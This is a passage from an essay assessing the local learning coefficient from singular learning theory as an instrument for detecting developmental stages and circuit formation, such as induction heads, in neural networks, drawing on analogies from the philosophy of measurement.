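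Some mechanisms grow without a change in the estimate. The induction circuit began to form in the middle of LM2, where the LLC curve has no stage boundary. In Pythia-1B, the count of constrained directions hardly tracked the growing influence of the circuit's components, apparently because they mainly strengthened existing constraints.

Barez and colleagues describe work by Singh and colleagues in which many attention heads gradually became induction heads, and their combined effect produced the sharp improvement in behaviour. If mechanisms often form this way, dividing training at plateaus will miss the start of the process even with a perfect estimator.

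These measurements can change even when no circuit forms. The toy autoencoder's LLC estimate drifted most at a sparsity where no transition occurred. The maze agent's estimate fell while its policy stayed the same. In Pythia-1B, the Fisher trace of every component, whether or not it belonged to the bracket circuit, fell during training by a median factor of 9.4 and rose again late.

Drift of this kind can make two unrelated curves look connected. Over all of Pythia-1B's training, the Fisher trace had a median correlation of 0.59 with a component's ablation effect. When Ji and colleagues controlled for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step, the correlation fell to 0.15. Some drift may be a real simplification, as the network finds a more degenerate version of the same solution. But someone who sees only the curve cannot distinguish such a simplification from the formation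 of a new mechanism.

Internal model selection does not explain why the LLC estimate fell in LM3, LR3 and LR4 while the loss was also falling. Hoogland and colleagues interpret the falls as simplification. They note a precedent from Angelica Chen and colleagues, who found that two other measures of complexity spiked when a language model developed attention to syntax. The falls may therefore be real, and other measures of complexity may show them too.

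However, interpreting a rise as structure forming and a fall as the network simplifying weakens the test, because either direction can then count as a success. The direction is informative only if researchers derive it beforehand, as they did for modular addition and the maze. Even then, a late or missing transition does not necessarily contradict the theory, because the bounded terms of the free energy can delay or remove a transition. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that changing the prior is enough to do this.

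### Searching many measures for a match

Hoogland and colleagues write that, after dividing training into stages, they "search for concomitant changes" in behaviour and structure. The obvious objection is that such a search is likely to succeed because it covers so many measures. They report at least eight kinds for the language model and ten for the regression transformer, several of them calculated separately for each attention head. Most of these measures change at some point during training, and every change falls within one stage or another.

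Requiring a change to fall near a boundary is a weaker test than it may seem, because matches can easily arise by chance. A turning point placed at random on a logarithmic scale between steps 100 and 50,000 has about a 24% chance of falling within 20% of one of the language model's four boundaries. With ten independent measures, each with one such turning point, the chance of at least two matches is about 73%. Real measures are not independent, and some have no clear turning point, so these figures are only a rough guide.

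The regression transformer's responses to inputs of unusual size changed course at about steps 1,000, 4,000, 23,000, 75,000 and 130,000. Only the first and last of these changes are close to stage boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the others may reveal additional substages in LR2 and LR3. They may be right, but on this interpretation a change away from any boundary does not count against the method.

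Hoogland and colleagues report that they found no match for stages LM5 and LR5, which is the best reply to the objection that a match was inevitable with so many measures. Their choice of main measures was also not arbitrary, since earlier work by Olsson and colleagues had suggested several of them. In the one-layer model, the bigram, position and n-gram measures also changed together at a stage boundary.

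A search is also a reasonable way to use a new instrument. Hoogland and colleagues present the LLC as an "unsupervised" alternative to measures designed for a known mechanism, so it has to detect a change before anyone can explain it. But this justifies the search only as a source of hypotheses, which must then be tested on new networks. This defense of the search is convincing for step 900, where several measures change together in two architectures. It is much weaker for LM3 and LR3, where the proposed changes start before the stage or continue after it.

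### A test fixed beforehand

A better test would separate choosing the method from evaluating it. Researchers would use a few training runs to settle the sampler and the choices that affect the boundaries: checkpoint spacing, smoothing, time scale and tolerance. They would list the measures, give each a rule for dating its change, and state how close to a boundary that date must be to count as a match. They would then apply everything unchanged to networks trained from new seeds and report every measure, including those that didn't match.

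Parts of this already exist. Ji and colleagues used six of Pythia-1B's 154 checkpoints to choose their settings and based their statistics on the other 148. Elliott and colleagues counted a policy as present when the distance between it and the agent's action probabilities was at most 15% of the maximum possible. The amount of computation is also manageable. Using fewer sampling chains, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC curve for additional language models in about two TPU hours per run.

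The number of matches would need a baseline. One option is to place the same number of boundaries at random on the logarithmic scale many times and count the matches. Another is to take boundaries from the loss or the Hessian trace. Barez and colleagues also describe a method that fits a hidden Markov model to ordinary training metrics and divides the run where the state changes. Such a model assumes that a process switches between a few unobserved states. If these boundaries matched the mechanisms as well as the LLC's boundaries do, the LLC would have no special advantage.

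The test should also alter the time at which the mechanism forms. Olsson and colleagues did this with a smeared key, an architectural change that gives each attention head direct information about the previous token. One-layer models then acquire in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquire it earlier. If the boundaries of LM4 mark the formation of induction heads, a smeared key should move those boundaries earlier too. In networks trained with no weight on induction patterns, LM4 should disappear while the boundary at step 900 remains. Both interventions might also change the size of the LLC estimates for other reasons, so the test should rely on the timing of the boundaries.

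### Evidence gathered after training

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective" and make the same criticism of nearly all claims that changes inside a network give early warning of its behaviour. But forecasting of this general kind is possible. In work the survey describes, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

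The judgement is fair for stages, although some LLC research has made other kinds of predictions. The theory predicted the direction of change in the maze, and Wang and Murfet predicted how new training data would affect networks they had not yet trained. Neither prediction was about when a transition would happen in a run still in progress.

The usual way of finding stage boundaries cannot forecast a transition, because it can identify a plateau only after the LLC curve has started to move again. The LLC estimate peaks before a network generalises on modular addition, so the peak might serve as an early warning, but the Hessian trace also peaks beforehand. To test the warning, researchers would have to fix a rule for recognising the peak during training, then measure on new runs how often generalisation follows and how long it takes.

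The theory is of little help in predicting that delay. Cullen and colleagues use the LLC to address which solution the posterior prefers, and they treat when SGD reaches it as a separate question about the dynamics of optimisation. A forecast of the timing would therefore have to rely on regularities observed in earlier runs.

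## Which way theory and instrument have influenced each other

The local learning coefficient (LLC) has something in common with both thermometers and gravitational-wave detectors. People used thermometers for more than two centuries before thermodynamics explained their readings and provided a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. Physicists designed gravitational-wave detectors, by contrast, to find something that general relativity had already predicted.

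### Thermometers and gravitational-wave detectors

In a 2004 book, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang described a problem that early users of thermometers faced. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, they had to know the temperature, which already required a reliable thermometer. NYU lecture notes titled *Inventing Temperature* reproduce Chang's comparison of mercury, alcohol and water thermometers, which agree at 0 and 100 degrees but differ in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

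The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* summarises Chang's account of how the concept of temperature and the instruments for measuring it improved each other in rounds. People started from the sensation of hot and cold and built devices that put objects in roughly the same order. These devices then made the concept more precise. As instruments became steadier, they allowed sharper tests of theory, and the improved theory helped people build steadier instruments.

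The theory of gravitational waves came before the instruments that first detected them in 2015. Physicists could calculate the signal that two merging black holes should produce, so the most sensitive searches compare LIGO and Virgo data with a library of predicted signals.

The LLC resembles gravitational-wave detectors in that the theory came first. Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient 22 years before anyone could estimate it in a large network. But nobody had calculated what the LLC curve of a language model should look like, so Hoogland and colleagues had no predicted signal to search for. Their method is closer to the gravitational-wave searches that assume little about the signal and look for excess power in at least two detectors at once. A single LLC curve has no second measurement to check it against, although estimates from a different sampler could partly provide one.

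In daily use, the LLC estimate is more like an early thermometer, because researchers trust the order of its readings and not their values. Even here it compares poorly. The three liquids in Chang's table disagree about the numbers but put all five temperatures in the same order, whereas two LLC estimates can swap places when the tether changes. (A water thermometer has this fault near freezing, because water contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees.)

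Both comparisons fail because of what is being measured. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that interpretability reverses the usual order of the natural sciences. Physicists look for a formal description of something they observe, whereas interpretability researchers already have the complete formal description of a network and use experiments to understand it. They can read every weight exactly and change any of them. An LLC estimate is therefore an approximate calculation about a known object, and its errors come from the approximation. The data is an exception, because the LLC depends on the population loss and nobody can write down the distribution that produces ordinary text.

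Researchers can check LLC estimates by building a network whose LLC is known exactly.

### A theorem, an approximation and an analogy

Singular learning theory gave researchers a quantity, a procedure for estimating it, and a reason to treat plateaus as stage boundaries. Some of these are much better supported than others.

The quantity follows from theorems. Besides the volume law, there is a second definition, which mathematicians use to calculate it. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) states it in terms of the function

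ζ(s) = ∫ (R(w) − R(w_min))^s dw,

where R is the expected loss and the integral runs over a bounded region. The integral converges for positive s, and the resulting formula extends to negative values, where it becomes infinite at certain points called poles. The learning coefficient is the distance from zero to the nearest pole. For the loss w² between −1 and 1, the integral is 2/(2s + 1), which has a pole at −1/2, so the coefficient is 1/2. For w₁²w₂⁴ it is 4/((2s + 1)(4s + 1)). The nearest pole is at −1/4, which gives the same coefficient of 1/4 as the volume law. No experiment could change these values.

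The procedure needs approximations, which Lau and colleagues describe as a "series of engineering steps". Some are easy to overlook. Researchers usually estimate the LLC with the same data they used to find the minimum, though Lau and colleagues saw no harm from this. The transformers' loss also isn't strictly the negative log-likelihood that the theory requires, because it adds up predictions from overlapping stretches of the same text. Hoogland and colleagues found that this overlap had no significant effect on their estimates.

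The sampler settings are a bigger problem, because the theory gives little guidance on them. Lakkapragada tuned them separately for each of five experiments to keep the estimates numerically stable, and the step sizes ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003. For one set of SGLD runs on Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues calibrated the sampler on attention heads at a single checkpoint, then scaled the settings by hand for larger parts of the network.

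The mathematics does not determine how to divide the LLC curve into stages, and Hoogland and colleagues say that their use of plateaus as boundaries rests on an analogy. In the theory, the posterior settles near one solution and then jumps to another as data accumulate. They expect a large network to change more gradually, with brief pauses that appear as plateaus in the curve. They also draw on nonlinear dynamics, where changes in the shape of a potential can explain how a system develops in stages, as in some models of cell development. They note that work in that field focuses more on degeneracy at the boundaries, while they emphasise how degeneracy changes between them.

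If induction heads had formed in the middle of a long stage, that would have counted against the use of plateaus but not against the volume law. So the good match at step 900 supports the use of plateaus but not the theorems.

### Can the estimates support the theory?

Using an instrument's readings as evidence for a theory may seem circular if the theory is needed to interpret them. Allan Franklin, a philosopher of physics, gave the example of testing whether objects expand when heated with a mercury thermometer, which itself works only if mercury expands when heated. Franklin's solution is to calibrate it against a thermometer that works on a different principle, such as one that measures the pressure of a gas kept at constant volume.

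Doboszewski and Elder (2025) argue in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?* that nearly all measurement depends on theory and that this dependence is often harmless. It becomes a problem when the method makes a result that contradicts the theory impossible or very unlikely, or when no independent check exists. When Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron, he assumed that electric charge comes in fixed units, but his experiment could still have shown that it does not.

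By this standard, the sampling experiment on the toy autoencoder was a fair test. Chen and colleagues used the free energy formula to predict where the posterior would jump, and the sampled posterior could have jumped at a very different sample size or not at all. The claim that the LLC estimate changes when a circuit forms is also testable, because attention scores and ablations can detect the circuit without using singular learning theory.

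At present, LLC curves of language models are not evidence that the models' stages are phase transitions in the theory's sense. Nobody knows the critical points of such a network, so there is no independent way to tell whether it moved from one to another. An unexpected curve also wouldn't refute the claim, because its defenders could appeal to the bounded terms of the free energy or to the fact that the checkpoints aren't minima.

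Some philosophers think people can easily exaggerate how much instruments depend on theory. *Schematizing the Observer and the Epistemic Content of Theories* (2019) argues that gravitational-wave detectors do not depend on general relativity in any interesting sense. Physicists build the detectors and analyze their data using more basic concepts, such as stress, strain and relative acceleration. They use general relativity to predict the signal and interpret a match.

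Similarly, the LLC estimator measures how much the loss rises when a sampler disturbs the weights, and someone who had never heard of singular learning theory could compute and plot the same number. Philosophers of measurement distinguish an instrument's reading from the conclusion people draw from it about the object. Here the reading is an average rise in loss, and only the conclusion that this number is a volume exponent requires the theory. This largely removes the risk of circularity when comparing the LLC with circuits, but it also means that a good match shows only that the network's sensitivity to disturbance changes when a circuit forms, which other theories could explain too.

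### Calibration and the experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins raised a related problem, the experimenters' regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) discusses. Scientists accept a result if it comes from a working apparatus, but they judge whether an apparatus works by whether it gives correct results. The main example was Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, which six other experiments failed to confirm. Collins thought that no formal test could settle who had the better detector, and that the community decided by negotiation.

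Franklin replied that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. The critics had fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors and found them in the output, while Weber's analysis missed such pulses. They had also exchanged data and programs, and had found no signal when they tried Weber's preferred analysis on their own data.

Deep linear networks are a test case for LLC estimation because Aoyagi derived exact values of the coefficient for them. These values use the same definition of the coefficient as the estimates but require no sampling, so comparing the two tests the estimation procedure. The comparison does not test whether the coefficient matters for how networks learn.

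Weber's critics tested the same apparatus that they used for the search, whereas LLC researchers change the sampler settings between the solved networks and the transformers. The LLC calibration therefore shows that the estimator can be accurate, but not that it was accurate on the language model. A more relevant test would use the language model's sampler settings on solved networks with a similar range of curvatures. The estimates would probably be too low, but the test would show whether they still rank the networks correctly.

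Adjusting the settings can be legitimate. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo, looking for particles with a fraction of the electron's charge, at first measured a continuous range of charges. After Morpurgo moved the plates of the apparatus further apart, the measured charges were all whole multiples of the electron's charge. The sociologist Andrew Pickering saw this as adjusting the apparatus until it agreed with a theory Morpurgo was willing to accept. According to the encyclopedia, however, decades of experiments had already established that charge comes in units, so an apparatus that could not reproduce this was faulty.

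A researcher can reasonably change the sampling settings when the LLC estimate at a minimum is negative or above half the parameter count, since both results are mathematically impossible. Changing them because the plateaus did not line up with induction heads would be circular. The published criteria for choosing settings mostly concern the stability of the sampling chains, which has nothing to do with circuits. Using such criteria is good practice, although a stable chain can still be far from the checkpoint.

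### Circuits as an independent check

Circuits found by other methods are the closest thing to an independent check on the LLC, but they depend on assumptions of their own. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the common belief that every network has one correct division into parts. For example, the number of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends on the experimenter's choices, and there is no principled way to choose between the results. Williams and colleagues argue for judging a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, so different divisions may be better for different purposes.

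If they are right, whether a stage matches a mechanism can depend on how one divides the network. A study that treats attention heads as the basic units could miss a change spread thinly over many of them. This is less of a problem for the boundary at step 900, because most of the evidence for it concerns the model's predictions, which don't depend on how one divides the network.

The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested two further reasons for trusting an instrument. One is that it agrees with different instruments. Biologists believe the small dense bodies they see in cells are real partly because microscopes that work on very different principles show the same pattern of dots, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all produced the same false image. The Hessian trace cannot fully serve as an independent check on the LLC, because the two are nearly proportional at some sampler settings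 and so are likely to share errors.

Hacking's other reason for trusting an instrument is that interventions have the effects one expects. If a biologist injects fluid into a cell and sees the cell swell, this supports both the observation and the microscope. Wang and Murfet ran this kind of experiment when they changed the training data and checked whether induction heads formed, although they relied on susceptibilities rather than an LLC curve. Nobody has yet delayed a circuit's formation and checked whether a stage boundary in the LLC curve moves with it.

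### What the theory gained from the instrument

The wish for an instrument even influenced which quantity researchers chose to measure. Watanabe's learning coefficient describes a whole model, and mathematicians had used local exponents mainly as a step towards calculating it. A researcher with a single checkpoint needs the local value itself, so Lau and colleagues introduced the LLC as a measure in its own right, together with its estimator.

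Later uses of the estimator required further theory. Studying the maze agent required a version of the free energy formula for regret, and the study of modular addition led to an exact learning coefficient for quadratic networks. Cai derived how batch noise and gradients affect the estimates because the estimator needed correcting.

These instruments also raised a new problem for research on sampling, because the LLC, susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions all require samples from the neighbourhood of one checkpoint rather than from the whole posterior. Hitchcock and Hoogland built their benchmark to test samplers on this local task. No one has yet explained why the samplers work as well as they do.

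Mathematicians now cite the estimator as a reason to work out more exact values and bounds. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Yuki Kurumadani writes that known values are useful for interpreting and validating the estimates. Earlier general bounds did not apply at singular points of the set of optimal parameters, and in some cases they were far from the known values. The paper's new bound for three-layer networks (an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer) covers a class of these points and applies to activation functions such as swish, which is x multiplied by the sigmoid of x.

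Kurumadani explains the bound as a shopping problem. Take a network with one input, one output and ten hidden units without biases, at the point where all 20 weights are zero, and suppose the correct output is always zero. The ten input weights provide a budget of 10. The items for sale are the terms of the activation function's power series, and the price of each term is its degree. One buys the cheapest items first and may buy a fraction of an item. The ten output weights limit the purchase to ten items. The LLC is at most half the number of items bought.

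| Activation function | Degrees of its terms | Items bought with 10 | Upper bound on the LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 1, 2, 4, 6, ... | First three for 7, then half of the fourth | 1.75 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 1, 3, 5, 7, ... | First three for 9, then a seventh of the fourth | 1.57 |

A regular model with 20 parameters would have a coefficient of 10. For networks with one input, the rule reproduces the known exact values. With more inputs, the true LLC can be lower than the bound.

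Such bounds could make failed estimates easier to spot. Hitchcock and Hoogland recognise some failures because the estimate exceeds half the parameter count, which would be 10 here. An estimate of 5 would pass that check despite being far above 1.75. But the bound applies only to small single-hidden-layer networks that can represent the true function exactly, and nobody has a comparable result for a transformer.

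Other recent papers provide new test cases for the estimator. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact coefficient for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. It notes that Wang and colleagues had no exact values to compare with their refined LLC estimates. Freezing all but two weights of a network with polynomial activations can make the loss a polynomial of this kind, so the algorithm could supply some of those values. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) derives exact LLCs for certain solutions in which the unused columns of two weight matrices are zero, and suggests running the SGLD estimator on those solutions.

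The mathematics has so far advanced faster than the testing. Exact values for models other than deep linear networks would help show whether the estimator is also accurate for those models.

Some of this work belongs to a tradition older than the instrument. Mathematicians have calculated learning coefficients since the early 2000s, and statisticians used Watanabe's criterion to choose between models long before anyone applied it to a transformer. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) is a recent example that studies a classical statistical model. The estimator gave researchers a new reason to study neural networks in particular, but the field did not depend on it.

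### Have the estimates changed a core claim?

No LLC estimate has yet led researchers to revise a core claim of singular learning theory. The volume law and the free energy formula are theorems, so an estimate could show only that they don't apply to a given network. Estimates could overturn only the claims about training, which are that networks pass through phase transitions, that free energy explains the order of these transitions, and that the transitions organise a network's internal structure.

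The falls in the LLC of the regression transformer are the clearest challenge to these claims, because internal model selection does not explain them. The theory has survived them, which fits Thomas Kuhn's argument that scientists usually accept a theory before they can measure its quantities well, and that measurements count against it only when a rival explains them better. The best-developed rival here, the theory of deep linear networks, does not explain the falls either.

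An anomaly can end up strengthening a theory. Astronomers repeatedly found small errors in the predicted orbits of planets and improved the predictions by adding the pull of another body. Doboszewski and Elder cite this as a case in which measurements that assume a theory provide strong evidence for it. Singular learning theory would have a comparable success if researchers calculated how far the collapse of normalisation weights should lower the LLC and then measured a fall of that size. The simplest calculation, which assumes that every freed attention weight had been constrained, predicts a much larger fall than the one observed.

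Researchers have become more cautious in stating their expectations. The 2023 proposal for developmental interpretability included the conjecture that most transitions described in deep learning papers are phase transitions in the theory's sense. Hoogland and colleagues later wrote that changes in larger models may be more gradual. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say the field aims to answer whether the development of capabilities can be described as phase transitions. This retreat is sensible, but nobody has presented it as a correction forced by the estimates.

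Chen and Murfet come closest to a revision by treating the sampler's temperature as a choice of resolution, so that an estimate describes degeneracy at a chosen scale instead of approximating one true exponent. Thermometers changed the concept of temperature in a similar way. Chen and Murfet's interpretation would resolve some of the trouble with calibration, since an estimate far from the exact LLC would no longer count as an error. But the theorems about the exact LLC would then be less informative about the number that researchers plot.

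### Induction heads and the science of deep learning

Researchers found induction heads without using singular learning theory. Nelson Elhage and colleagues described them in small transformers in 2021. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues noticed a bump in the loss curve early in training and found that, during the same period, induction heads formed and the models' ability to learn from context improved sharply. They then tested the link by ablating heads and changing the architecture.

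This work gave developmental interpretability its best-known test case, so part of the LLC's credibility comes from a discovery made without it. The multigram circuit is the main example of LLC estimates leading to a discovery, although simpler measures might have led to the same heads. The LLC may have an advantage when researchers don't know which ability to look for. Olsson and colleagues, who didn't use the LLC, had to think of measuring in-context learning before they could see it improve.

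Induction heads were also among the findings that prompted mathematical work on how such mechanisms arise, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares deep learning today to the steam engine, which was in use before thermodynamics and helped to motivate it.

Their paper argues that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, a mathematical theory of training that makes quantitative predictions. As evidence they cite solvable models, useful limits, simple empirical laws, progress in understanding hyperparameters, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks. They discuss singular learning theory briefly, separately from these five lines of evidence, as a neighbouring approach with the same goal and different tools, and think the two communities could learn from each other.

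Simon and colleagues want predictions that simple, repeatable measurements can confirm, and a theory that greatly reduces the need to tune hyperparameters. The estimator for the local learning coefficient (LLC) doesn't yet meet that standard, because researchers still tune its settings by hand. Simon and colleagues also leave open whether training favours functions that are simple in some precise sense. Their candidate measures of simplicity are Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes the function), circuit complexity, the size of the weights "or something else". The LLC could be another such measure, but nobody has shown that it tracks the simplicity of functions in general.

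The two approaches could already be combined to study the effect of the learning rate. Lau and colleagues found lower LLC estimates in image classifiers trained with higher learning rates. Simon and colleagues describe recent work showing that gradient descent on the full dataset behaves like a smooth descent with an added curvature penalty whose strength depends on the learning rate. Since LLC estimates at a finite temperature depend heavily on curvature, this penalty might explain the result without involving singularities. But the image classifiers were trained on small batches, for which the theory is less complete. One could test the explanation by training networks at several learning rates, calculating the LLC estimate that their curvature alone implies, and checking whether the measured estimate differs.
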